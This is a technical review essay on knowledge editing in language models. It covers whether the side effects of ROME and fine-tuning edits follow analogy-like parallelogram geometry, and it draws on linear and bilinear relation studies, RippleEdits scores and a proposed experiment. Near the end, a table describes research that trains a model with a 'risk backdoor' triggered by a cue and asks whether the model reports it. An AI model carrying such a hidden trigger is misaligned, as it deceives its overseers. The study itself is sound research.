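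| Question about the Louvre | Before the edit | Parallelogram, France to Italy | Parallelogram, France to Egypt | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Italy | Egypt | The new country |
| City | Paris | Rome | Cairo | The new country |
| Language | French | Italian | Arabic | The new country |
| Currency | Euro | Euro | Pound | The new country |

The currency question provides a different kind of test because the parallelogram predicts that its answer won't change after the Italian edit. If the edit spread by promoting words that resemble "Egypt", the answer to the language question would more likely become "Egyptian" than "Arabic".

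### Parallelograms between words

An edit can only produce such steps if the model already represents facts in a suitable form. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, trace the idea of such a form to the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who proposed in 1973 that concepts are points in a space and relations are the differences between them. Rumelhart and Abrahamson used multidimensional scaling, which turns similarities into distances, to place a small set of animal names in a space. To complete "rat is to pig as goat is to ...", they started at goat, took the same step that leads from rat to pig, and looked for the nearest animal.

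The parallelogram model attracted little further work until 2013, when word2vec produced vectors for a large vocabulary from patterns in text. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen". Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) summarise two objections to such results in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. Linzen showed in 2016 that the predicted point often lies closest to one of the three input words, so the expected answer comes first only because the test excludes those words. Rogers and colleagues showed in 2017 that success depends largely on how similar the three input words are to one another, and less on the relation between them.

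Linzen's objection applies to side effects. Adding the France-to-Egypt step to "French" may give a point whose nearest word is still "French", which would mean the answer doesn't change. A forecast that excludes the old answer from the candidates would miss this and appear more accurate than it is.

The fit also varies between relations. Chen and colleagues collected ratings of how similar the relations in two word pairs were, and compared them with the angle between the pairs' difference vectors. The vectors predicted the ratings best for relations such as soldier to gun, but failed to predict them for synonyms and opposites.

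In another experiment, Chen and colleagues showed people one word pair and then the other shortly afterwards. Reversing the order significantly changed the ratings for 77 of 500 comparisons, where chance would produce about 25. People rated "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run" at 4.76 out of 7 in that order and at 2.36 in the other. The angle between two vectors doesn't depend on their order, so it can't account for the difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the words in a pair can be related in several ways and that the first pair determines which relation people look for. Counterparts can be ambiguous for the same reason. The Louvre's Italian counterpart could be the Uffizi, which is also an art museum, or the Quirinal, which is also a former royal palace in the capital. Capitals, official languages and currencies make better test questions because they usually have one definite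 counterpart.

### Parallelograms inside language models

Word2vec has one vector per word, while a language model's hidden states also carry spelling, grammar and context. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested whether this extra information hides the parallelograms. They took hidden states from Llama 2 7B for words in a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", then computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the result was closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task.

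Analogy arithmetic on raw hidden states was right 47 per cent of the time. Transforming the states with the weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of earlier words raised accuracy to 80 per cent. For capitals, this matched the model's own accuracy when it answered the question directly after seeing five examples. The transformation can be reduced to 256 of the model's 4,096 dimensions without losing accuracy, so the useful structure occupies a small part of the space. A different set of heads, which copy exact tokens, worked better for changes of spelling such as "code" to "coding".

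The same transformations could help to analyse an edit. If δ is mainly a semantic step, the transformation for meanings should preserve it. If δ mainly forces the model to output a particular word, the transformation for tokens should preserve more of it. A weak match between δ and the raw difference between Italy and France wouldn't be enough to decide between these two explanations, because the raw states also contain a lot of other information.

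Feucht and colleagues compared states with one another but didn't check whether the model uses such steps to answer questions. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) checked this for GPT-2 Medium. When the model answers that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, its intermediate predictions switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw" at one MLP. They recorded that MLP's output and inserted it in the last six layers while the model read a meaningless text that repeated "table mug free China".

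The inserted vector made "Beijing" the most probable next word. Across countries, the right capital city typically rose from about tenth place to third, and it came first in 21.3 per cent of cases. In about 37 per cent, the vector had no real effect. Similar vectors put the right answer first in 53.5 per cent of cases for capitalising a word and 7.8 per cent for forming the past tense. When Merullo and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-J, the effects on capital cities and past tenses were weaker.

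If the same vector leads from China to Beijing and from Poland to Warsaw, then the step from Poland to China equals the step from Warsaw to Beijing. The experiment is therefore causal evidence for an approximate parallelogram between countries and capitals. It isn't evidence that an edit follows this parallelogram, because the vector acts at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, while ROME makes its change at the subject's name.

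Merullo and colleagues tested six more relations and found no sign of the mechanism in those where several inputs share an answer, including the relation from a country to its official language. GPT-2 Medium still gave the right language 71 per cent of the time, so it must use some other mechanism. An exact parallelogram is impossible for such relations. If the same step led from both Argentina and Mexico to Spanish, Argentina and Mexico would have to be the same point. The relation from landmarks to countries has the same problem, since France has many landmarks.

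A linear map is more flexible than a fixed step, because multiplying by a matrix can discard whatever distinguishes Argentina from Mexico. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues tested this form on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. They approximated the final hidden state o by a function of the subject's hidden state s:

o ≈ βW_r s + b_r

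They found W_r by averaging the model's Jacobian over eight subjects. For 48 per cent of the relations, the approximation gave the same next token as the full model for most subjects. A fixed step, o = s + b, did worse for every category of relation. The approximation also failed for some relations that the full model completed correctly, such as the chief executives of companies.

W_r is the average of the Jacobians J_q that the hypothesis depends on, so it can be used to compute a separate forecast for each question, αβW_r δ, before anyone makes the edit. Hernandez and colleagues needed the factor β > 1 because the derivative alone underestimated how far the output moves. They attribute this to layer normalisation, which rescales hidden states, so that the size of the output change no longer matches the size of the input change. The predicted direction of a side effect may therefore be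 more reliable than its predicted size.

This would work much better for some relations than for others. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) fitted such approximations to OLMo-3-7B, a newer model. The approximations matched the model's own answer 87.5 per cent of the time for a country's capital and 7.5 per cent of the time for a person's father. These figures may be somewhat too high, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β on the same subjects they scored.

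They could largely predict which relations a linear approximation would capture without using the relations themselves. They estimated what the model would produce after a neutral prompt such as "France is known for", and checked how highly this estimate ranked the answer to each question. Across 28 relations, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the approximation's accuracy. If this result carries over to edits, counterparts should appear most often for properties that are already prominent in the subject's hidden state. A landmark's country should be fairly prominent, because the model mentioned the right country in free text for 56 per cent of 836 landmarks. It mentioned a country's currency for only 20 per cent of the countries tested.

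A high match rate can also have a trivial cause. When Rohweder and colleagues asked a model which university each of 91 people had attended, the first token of its answer was "University" for 54 of them. A linear approximation can get those cases right without identifying any particular university.

### Parallel steps that stay within one relation

Most of this evidence concerns steps between whole concepts. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose a more detailed structure, in which a hidden state combines pairs of fillers and roles. In "the actor will see the chef", "actor" fills the role of subject and "chef" the role of object. If f_i is the vector for a filler and r_i the vector for its role, the sentence corresponds to the matrix

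M = Σ f_i r_iᵀ

A linear map then turns M into the hidden state. Replacing "actor" with "doctor" changes M by (f_doctor − f_actor)r_subjectᵀ, whatever the rest of the sentence contains. Because the map is linear, the hidden state also changes by the same vector each time, so the hidden states of two such sentence pairs form a parallelogram.

In small recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens, the arithmetic ranked the right sequence first in 99.2 per cent of cases, even though Zhang and McCoy kept the input sequences among the candidates. For large language models, they plot the analogy accuracies but do not state the values. Using simple sentences like the one about the chef, they report that the filler-role structure explains 71 per cent of the variation in hidden states for Qwen3-8B, 64 per cent for OLMo-2-13B and 74 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. It explains 90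 to 94 per cent for three models built to represent whole sentences.

The fillers in these sentences are words that the model has just read, so the result may not hold for facts stored in its weights. If it did, it would narrow the parallelogram hypothesis. Suppose the state M at "Louvre" binds France to a country role and French to a language role. A clean edit from France to Italy adds (f_Italy − f_France)r_countryᵀ to M. To read the language, the model multiplies M by a vector u_language, which is orthogonal to the vectors of all the other roles. Since r_countryᵀu_language = 0, the edit doesn't change the language that the model reads.

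With this structure, the countries of other landmarks would shift in parallel while their languages stayed French, so parallel movement among answers to one question would not guarantee it across questions. The languages would change to "Italian" only if the roles partly overlapped or a later computation derived the language from the country. The next section covers whether models derive one fact from another in this way, along with bilinear relations.

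### Good analogies without parallel activations

A model can complete analogies well even if its activations don't form parallelograms, so its answers to analogy puzzles are weak evidence about the hypothesis. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues gave six recent models 846 puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to ...", and asked people to rate the models' completions and those of earlier human participants. Five of the six models received higher average ratings than the humans. The advantage disappeared when the comparison included only each group's most common answer, so it came mainly from the many uncommon, weak answers that humans gave.

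They then measured how closely each completion fitted a parallelogram in GloVe, a set of word vectors similar to word2vec. An improvement in fit of one standard deviation predicted a rating 0.193 standard deviations higher. When they measured fit in the activations of four of the models instead, the same improvement predicted a rating only 0.033 to 0.094 standard deviations higher. Fit in GloVe therefore predicts how good people consider an analogy better than fit in the activations of the models that produced it.

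The activations may still contain parallelograms. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues used many puzzles with loose relations, such as joke to laughter, and they tested raw activations, in which Feucht and colleagues also found the arithmetic much less accurate. Even so, a forecast of side effects has to use steps measured in the edited model itself, because steps from an external set of word vectors may only capture which new answers a person would find fitting.

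The study also suggests a baseline that ignores A and B and ranks words by their similarity to C. This placed 89 per cent of the models' completions in the top 0.1 per cent of the vocabulary, compared with 86 per cent for the parallelogram. Under the equivalent rule for side effects, a changed answer would be a close neighbour of the old one, so French would become Spanish or Italian whatever the edit.

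### What edited models have shown so far

A limited literature search found no study that compares the shifts in an edited model's other answers with a predicted analogy step, which would test the hypothesis directly. Some studies have measured parts of what such a test would need.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) examines which parts of a model raise or lower an answer's score after a successful edit. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, attention in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the new object's gain, while attention and MLPs in the middle layers together suppressed the old object. A step from France to Italy likewise has to add what is Italian and remove what is French. But the analysis covers only the edited facts. For another landmark that receives 30 per cent of δ, a linear reading would require the gain and the suppression to shrink in the same proportion. Attention may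 not scale this way, because a change in the hidden state can also change how strongly later tokens attend to it.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) compares, layer by layer, the directions in which editing and later fine-tuning move a model's activations. Fine-tuning an edited model moves them nearly at right angles to the movement caused by the edit. The same measurement could test for the parallelogram if it compared the edit's movement with a semantic step instead of with fine-tuning.

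There is also a geometric explanation that doesn't involve meaning. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that hidden states vary very little along some directions, so even a small edit can overwhelm the normal signal there. A shift of 0.1 is minor where states typically vary by 10, but it is as large as the signal itself where they vary by 0.1. Under this account, an edit could change the Louvre's language because δ happens to have a component along one of these low-variance directions, and there would be no reason for the new answer to be Arabic.

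### A decisive test

The test needs edits whose effects on other answers are easy to tell apart, such as changing a French landmark's country to Egypt. Each edit should start from a fresh copy of the model so that disturbances don't accumulate. The questions should be about other French landmarks and shouldn't mention the edited one, so that the model can't copy the new object by attending to the edited landmark's name.

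Few landmarks will receive much of the change from a real edit. Researchers can instead take the unedited model, add δ to the hidden state at another landmark's name, and vary its strength from 0.1 to 1. This shows what the step does to an answer without waiting for an edit that happens to reach it. They can also replace δ with other vectors of the same length:

| Vector added at the other landmark's name | What it tests |
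|---|---|
| δ from the edit, France to Egypt | Whether the edit's own step leads to the Egyptian counterpart |
| Average difference between Egyptian and French landmarks | Whether later layers can read a clean step |
| δ from an edit of the same landmark, France to Japan | Whether the new answer depends on the new country |
| A random vector | Whether any disturbance would produce the same answer |

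For each question, the predicted shift is the unedited model's average final hidden state for Egyptian landmarks minus its average for French ones, leaving out the landmark under test. The researchers would measure the cosine between the predicted and actual shifts, and record the model's probabilities and full answer. A positive cosine alone wouldn't be enough, since the step towards Japan might also produce one. The old answer and "Egypt" must remain among the candidate answers.

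The forecast should also beat three rules for what a changed answer becomes: "Egypt", a close neighbour of the old answer, and the model's second choice before the edit. These rules and the vectors in the table are the null models.

The relations tested should range from those that a linear map approximates well to those that it doesn't. For landmarks, the questions can cover city, language and currency. For edits to a company's home country, they could also cover its chief executive, a relation for which Hernandez and colleagues found a poor linear fit. If linear reading explains the side effects, the predicted shifts should be most accurate for the relations where W_r is most accurate. Researchers should measure the accuracy of W_r again in the model they edit, and choose answers that can be identified by their first token.

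The number of edits matters more than the number of questions, because all the questions after one edit share the same δ. Suppose the Egyptian counterpart appears in 20 per cent of cases after the Egyptian edit and in 10 per cent after the Japanese one. Detecting this difference with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level would take about 200 independent edits of each kind.

The hypothesis would fail if, in a sample of that size, the Egyptian δ produced "Arabic", "Cairo" and "pound" no more often than the Japanese δ did. The average difference between landmarks would then help explain why. If it produced the right counterparts, later layers can use a clean step, but ROME doesn't produce one. If it also failed, the model probably doesn't use such steps linearly at that layer, and a cleaner editor wouldn't help. An increase in "Egypt" on every question would point to copying.

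Even if the Egyptian δ produced its own counterparts, the researchers would still need to repeat the comparison on models with the edit in their weights. In those models, other tokens in the prompt also receive a share of δ, and the answers are likely to change only for the landmarks with the largest spillover coefficients.

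## Whether logical consequences follow the same geometry

If an edit makes someone a citizen of Egypt instead of France, the model should also name a different head of state for that person's country. Such logical consequences have a correct answer, so they can test the geometric account in a way that side effects can't. Edited models often fail to update the capital, language and head of state of the person's country, though these would change without further training if the step from France to Egypt in activation space captured the meaning of the edit.

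### How often consequences follow an edit

RippleEdits, the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests each edit on six criteria that cover both logical consequences and side effects. The table illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The ROME scores are averages over three collections of edits to GPT-2 XL. The AlphaEdit scores come from *SUIT*, which used 100 edits to well-known subjects.

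| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer | ROME, 2023 | AlphaEdit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | 26.5% | 21.0% |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | 37.9% | 48.2% |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe | 37.7% | 0% |
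| Subject aliasing | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Carminowe | – | 100% |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson | – | 100% |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before | 37.6% | 59.7% |

Cohen and colleagues tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT on models with up to 20 billion parameters. They counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model already knew the necessary facts. Even so, average accuracy over the six criteria was between 38 and 66 per cent. Accuracy varied widely between criteria. It was at least 86.8 per cent on aliases, but ROME's accuracy on logical generalisation in GPT-J was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen facts and 5.5 per cent for facts about popular subjects.

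In samples of 200 failed questions from each of three models, ROME left the old answer in place in only 20 to 27 per cent of cases. In the rest, the answer changed to a wrong or unrelated one, or the model avoided the question with a phrase such as "a mystery". The samples seem to include questions whose answer should have stayed the same, and for those an unchanged answer can't be a failure. The share of unchanged answers is therefore probably higher among failed questions about logical consequences.

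Some of the successes may not be real consequences either. *PropMEND* (2025), which trains a second network to make edits spread, found that 31.9 per cent of the questions in its RippleEdits test set have answers that appear word for word in the edited fact. A model can get some of these right by copying the new object.

Newer scores are hard to compare with older ones. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports a combined score of 0.15 for ROME and 0.17 for AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 7B, but this doesn't mean that editors have become worse. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that RippleEdits scores cover only the edits that pass a first check. Between 18 and 99 edits passed in its own tests, depending on the condition, so two scores may describe quite different sets of facts.

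In tests from both 2023 and 2026, models handled the consequences of a new fact better when the fact was in the prompt than when an editor wrote it into the weights. Cohen and colleagues put "Imagine that" and the new fact before each question, which beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. In the 2026 comparison, a system that looks up the new fact and adds it to the prompt scored 0.44 on Qwen2.5, more than twice the score of either editor. The models can therefore draw at least some of the consequences that they miss after a weight edit.

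The algebra of the edited layer helps explain where the edits fail. A question about the profession of Prince's sibling contains Prince's name, so the layer returns roughly the full value change. If the answer is still wrong, the error comes from how later layers process that change. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain the name, so the edited key may never enter the layer. That fits AlphaEdit's score of zero, but not ROME's 37.7 per cent. ROME may have scored above zero because Cohen and colleagues let the models write up to 20 tokens, enough for a model to write "Prince" itself and trigger the edit.

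### Asking for the same fact in reverse

An edit can fail to carry over even to a restatement of the same fact. For example, an edit that makes B the husband of A may not make the model answer that A is the wife of B. *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) states that ROME edits were found in 2022 not to carry over to the reverse question, and that all editing algorithms have this problem. This failure resembles the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that start from B.

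For ROME, the spillover coefficient predicts the failure on questions that start from B, because they contain B's key and not A's. Unless the two keys overlap, the edit hardly changes B's value. For example, an edited model may say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, yet leave it out when asked about the landmarks of Rome.

Diffusion language models fill in masked words anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that they have reversal failures too, so reading direction alone doesn't cause the problem. The paper argues that a model may be able to represent the reverse fact even when an update fitted to one key doesn't affect how it answers the reverse question. Its editing method therefore builds keys from both sides of the statement.

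### Family trees and bilinear relations

Kim and colleagues argue that whether an edit also changes the reverse fact depends on how the model represents relations. To test this, they trained models from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families of ten people each, using eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For half of the families, they left out the father and mother facts. A model could still infer these, because in these families the husband of a boy's mother is his father, and the other half of the families had all the facts.

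They trained 27 models with about 206 million parameters each, varying the random seed and the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. All 27 learned the training facts perfectly. The models with a weight decay below 1 all did badly on the missing parents. Of those with stronger weight decay, some still failed while others were almost always right.

To see how the models represented relations, Kim and colleagues compared three probes, which are simple formulas for predicting the object from the model's hidden states. The linear probe is the matrix approximation that Hernandez and colleagues used, and the translational probe is the fixed step behind a parallelogram. The bilinear probe scores each possible pair of subject s and object o with a matrix for the relation:

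f_r(s, o) = sᵀM_r o

In this form, transposing a relation's matrix reverses the relation. Since sᵀM_r o = oᵀM_rᵀs, the transpose gives the same score with subject and object swapped, so transposing the matrix for "husband" gives one for "wife". Multiplying matrices combines relations, such as "husband" and "mother" into "father".

In a model that had inferred the missing parents, the bilinear probe was right more than 95 per cent of the time in the middle layers, on families that Kim and colleagues hadn't used to fit it. A probe that identified only the family and the relation would score one third, and the linear and translational probes scored near or below that. The transposed and multiplied matrices also predicted the right relatives in this model. In a model that had failed to infer the parents, none of the three probes worked well.

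The bilinear probe has an advantage, because Kim and colleagues fitted about 800,000 parameters per relation to labelled pairs, while they computed the linear probe from the model's derivatives. But this flexibility can't be the whole explanation, since they found no such structure with the same probe in the model that had failed.

They then edited 50 husband facts in each model. For each edit, they fine-tuned the output matrix of one MLP, trying all 12 layers in turn. Each edit should also change the model's answers about who the new husband's wife is and who the children's father is. Both kinds of model learned the edited fact almost perfectly. The models that had inferred the missing parents also updated the related facts, while the others almost entirely failed to. The first group also kept more unrelated facts intact.

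Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear probe explained 94 per cent of the variation in how well edits spread to related facts (R² = 0.939). This figure may overstate how finely the probe can predict success, because the models mostly either inferred the missing parents or didn't, and two well-separated groups can produce a high R² even if the probe predicts nothing within each group. Kim and colleagues didn't disrupt the bilinear structure to see whether edits stopped spreading, so weight decay may have caused both the structure and the spread. Edits spread best from layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the structure was clearest. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to act while the model is still forming the representation.

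### What this means for parallelograms

The translational probe worked only for husband and wife. It can't work exactly for parents and children, because a mother and father have the same son, just as several countries share a language. Brothers and sisters are paired one to one in these families, so a fixed step could have worked for them, but the models didn't learn one.

An edit could still shift answers in parallel in a bilinear model. Adding δ to any subject's state changes the score of each candidate answer o by δᵀM_r o. The change is therefore the same for all facts with the same relation, but M_r differs between relations. For an edit from France to Egypt, the step from "French" to "Arabic" need not equal the step from "France" to "Egypt". To predict the language change, a forecast would have to pass the country step through the matrix for the language relation. A test that looks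 only for equal steps could therefore miss side effects that are predictable using these matrices.

Kim and colleagues didn't test ROME or any large pretrained model, and they think such a model is unlikely to represent all its knowledge in one form. Their models also learned from a clean set of facts with strict rules that don't always hold in the real world, where a mother's new husband doesn't become her children's father.

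### What small weight changes can guarantee

*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (Chang, Mucsányi and Oh, 2026) approaches the problem through gradients. To first order, if every small update that makes a statement more likely also makes its negation less likely, their gradients must point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1.

Chang and colleagues measured this for 410 pairs of prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", with "Paris" as the answer to both. The average cosine was 0.85 in Qwen3 4B, 0.86 in Qwen3 30B and 0.62 in Olmo 3 7B. A small gradient step that makes "Paris" more likely after the first prompt will therefore usually make it more likely after the second too. This fits the negation errors that Qin and colleagues found in edited models.

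The measurement covers only the last transformer block and the output layer. Both prompts have the same target word, and that alone may make their gradients similar there. The cosine could be lower in the middle layers that ROME edits.

Three theorems describe what the gradients would have to look like if every small update had the right logical consequences and unrelated facts could change independently.

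The first theorem, on negation, shows that each gradient must consist of products of two parts, one that depends only on the two entities and one that depends only on the relation. Negating the statement reverses the sign of the relation part and leaves the entity part unchanged.

The second theorem deals with reversed facts. "Ann is Ben's parent" and "Ben is Ann's child" state the same fact, so they need the same gradient. Swapping the two people can reverse the sign of the entity part only if changing "parent" to "child" also reverses the sign of the relation part, so that the two changes cancel. Such gradients are mathematically possible, but the measured cosines suggest that current models don't have them.

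The third theorem covers composition, where the requirements contradict each other. The head of state of Lena's country is Z if Lena is a citizen of some country and Z is that country's head of state. When only one country fits, this two-hop fact is a conjunction, "p and q". Chang and colleagues require its gradient to depend only on the gradients of p and q, in a way that preserves sums and multiples. They show that F, the rule for combining the two gradients, must then be bilinear, meaning it behaves like multiplication.

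Let u be the gradient of p. "p and p" means the same as p, so F(u, u) = u. The gradient of "not p" is −u, and "not p and not p" means the same as "not p", so F(−u, −u) = −u. But in a multiplication the two minus signs cancel, so F(−u, −u) = F(u, u) = u. Both results can hold only if u = 0, and a statement with a zero gradient doesn't respond to small updates.

The proof relies on the strong assumption that if the gradients of several statements cancel, they still cancel after "and q" is added to each statement. The gradients of p and "not p" cancel, so those of "p and q" and "not p and q" must cancel too. But in a model with consistent probabilities, the probabilities of these two statements add up to the probability of q. If the scores are probabilities, their gradients add up to the gradient of q, which is usually not zero. A perfectly consistent model would therefore break the assumption.

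Chang and colleagues stress that propagation can still happen when their condition fails, but the gradients don't guarantee it for every small update. A carefully chosen update may work, and so may one too large for the first-order rule to hold. In Qwen3 4B, the rule predicted changes well for single steps of up to 0.01 along the normalised gradient, but at 0.1 the actual changes were only about a fifth as large as predicted. Chang and colleagues don't say how large a typical knowledge edit is on this scale. Propagation did occur in the family models, where an edit to a woman's husband also changed who her children's father was.

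### Writing a fact in the form the model reads

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), a more practical study, suggests that much of the difficulty with two-hop questions comes from what editing writes into the model. Shi used questions such as who the head of state is in a certain person's country of citizenship. The model has to get from the person to the country, which Shi calls the bridge, and then from the country to its head of state.

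After fine-tuning on a new citizenship, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters stated the new country almost every time. But they answered only 30 per cent of 213 two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54 per cent for the same chains before the edit, even though they could already recall 86 to 91 per cent of the facts needed for the second hop. CaKE, a method that adds reasoning examples to the training text, did about as badly as plain fine-tuning. In 25 to 56 per cent of their errors, models trained with either method answered with the new country, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state. These are over-ripple errors like those Qin and colleagues described.

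Shi then compared the hidden state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", with the unedited model's state after reading the new country's name in "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5 7B, at the layer where the model finishes using the bridge, the state was closer to the new entity's than to the old one's for 23 per cent of questions before the edit and for only 38 per cent after fine-tuning. The model had learned to say "Japan", but its hidden state for the phrase was usually still closer to the old country's.

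On Qwen2.5, replacing this one state with the unedited model's state for the new entity raised accuracy from between 21 and 28 per cent across training methods to about 54 per cent. Substituting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent accuracy in any of the three models. This is causal evidence that later layers can use the new entity if they receive it in a familiar form.

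Shi's method, LEGIBLE, builds this into training by penalizing the distance between the bridge phrase's hidden state and the new entity's. A second penalty keeps the states of three other subjects with the same relation where they were. LEGIBLE uses no two-hop questions in training.

| Correct answers to two-hop questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before the edit | 54% | 51% | 52% |
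| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

On the Compositionality I questions from RippleEdits, LEGIBLE scored 49 to 63 per cent, compared with 29 to 31 per cent for CaKE. In a control experiment, Shi kept the rest of the method the same but instead pulled the bridge towards the vector that makes the model output the new entity's name. Accuracy fell to 22 or 23 per cent, below plain fine-tuning. Making the model output the right word is therefore a different goal from giving later layers a representation they can use, and standard fine-tuning mainly achieves the first.

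So the obstacle is at least partly in the representation that an edit creates, not only in the model's ability to combine facts. But Shi goes too far in calling the reasoning intact. Even in the unedited models, inserting a clean state for the bridge gave only 57 to 68 per cent correct answers, well below the share of second-step facts the models knew. The results don't contradict the third theorem, because LEGIBLE trains towards a chosen target over many steps, while the theorem concerns what every small update would do.

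A good bridge isn't enough if the edit depends on its subject's name, as AlphaEdit's results show. AlphaEdit did fairly well when the question named the edited subject. When the edited fact was the second step, its subject was the unnamed bridge, and AlphaEdit answered 2 to 12 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 73 to 94 per cent for LEGIBLE. The likely cause is that without the name the edit's key is missing, as with the founder of Paisley Park Records.

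LEGIBLE's better results on logical consequences came with more side effects. It kept only 46 to 66 per cent of the answers about other subjects with the same relation, while AlphaEdit kept 93 to 99 per cent. Shi doesn't report what the lost answers changed to, so it is unknown whether they moved towards the new entity's counterparts.

The replacement experiment answers part of an open question for the parallelogram hypothesis by showing that later layers can often derive further facts from a clean representation of a new entity. But Shi replaced the whole state at the bridge, whereas a bystander such as the Louvre keeps its own state and has only a fraction of the edit's value change added to it. Whether later layers would treat that mixture as a partial move towards Egypt remains untested.

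## Edits made by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes weights by gradient descent, and no formula gives the final weights in advance. A ROME edit shifts every value in one layer along a single line, but fine-tuning often changes many layers, and the shifts need not follow one line even within a layer. Researchers therefore have to measure whether its side effects follow semantic directions.

The algebra does cover the first step of training. Suppose we train on one sentence and change only the matrix W. Let kₜ be the key at token t of that sentence, and let uₜ be the gradient of the sentence's log-probability with respect to the layer's output at that token. A step of size η adds η Σ uₜkₜᵀ to W, so the value for any other key k changes by

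Δv(k) = η Σₜ (kₜ · k) uₜ

Unlike in a ROME edit, every token of the sentence contributes to the update, including words such as "located in". A fact that shares only those words with the edited one can therefore change too, which fits the finding that fine-tuning copies the new object to other facts with the same relation. How much it changes also depends on a plain dot product between keys, without the whitening that ROME uses to discount common directions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the key (2, −1) gets none of the change under ROME, but it gets 60 per cent of the edited key's change under fine-tuning if the edited key (2, 1) is the only one that contributes to the gradient step.

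Now suppose that all keys share a component m and are otherwise unrelated. The dot product kₜ · k is then about ‖m‖² for every unrelated key, and the formula gives them all the same change. A step of fine-tuning could thus act on unrelated text like a constant vector, added whatever the input. (This applies to plain gradient descent. The optimisers that researchers normally use rescale the step for each weight.)

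The training objective can cause further damage. Fine-tuning usually minimises cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the new answer. That probability can rise because the new answer's score rises or because other words' scores fall, so nothing preserves the order of the other words. *KLOD* adds penalties that keep their relative probabilities close to the original ones, and it stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches a set level. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, KLOD scored 44.8 per cent for unchanged predictions on unrelated prompts, compared with 1.9 and 1.8 per cent for the two most similar fine-tuning methods. Its edits carried over to paraphrases less often, at 47 per cent compared with 56 and 58 per cent. Much of the damage from fine-tuning may therefore come from the objective rather than from unavoidable overlap between facts.

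### One vector added to everything

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that some fine-tuned models do behave much as if training had added a constant vector. They studied cases in which a model applies what it learned in training to questions of a quite different kind. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model, on four tasks:

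| Task | Training examples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behaviour | Choices that are always risky, or always safe, without labels | Does the model describe itself as risky or safe? |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices when a trigger is present, safe ones otherwise | Does the model report that it has a backdoor? |
| Locations | Distances and directions from a city with a codename such as "City 12345" | Can the model name the city and answer other questions about it? |
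| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random six-letter name | Can the model describe the function in words and code? |

The locations task is the closest to a knowledge edit, because the model learns something new about one subject.

They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, the product of two narrow matrices, to add to them. Their adapters had rank 64, so an adapter on one matrix could move the layer's output in up to 64 independent directions. To see which it used, they recorded the vector the adapter added at each of 20 tokens in a training example and 20 tokens in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In all the tasks except the backdoor, almost every pair of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1. The adapter therefore moved the layer's output along nearly the same line for related and unrelated text,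 as a rank-one edit does, although the method didn't require this. Cosines don't measure length, so this result doesn't show whether the adapter moved the output as far on the Trafalgar passage as on the training example.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether moving along this line was enough to produce the behaviour. They extracted the direction from the adapter and added it as a fixed vector. This worked on the functions task in early layers, but less reliably than the adapter. They also trained a vector from scratch, adding it to the output of one MLP and leaving the weights unchanged. On the three tasks other than the backdoor, these vectors did at least as well as the adapters on the test questions. The researchers suggest that the model already has representations of concepts such as caution, that many later computations use them, and that training finds a vector that activates one.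 If so, side effects would appear wherever the model uses that concept.

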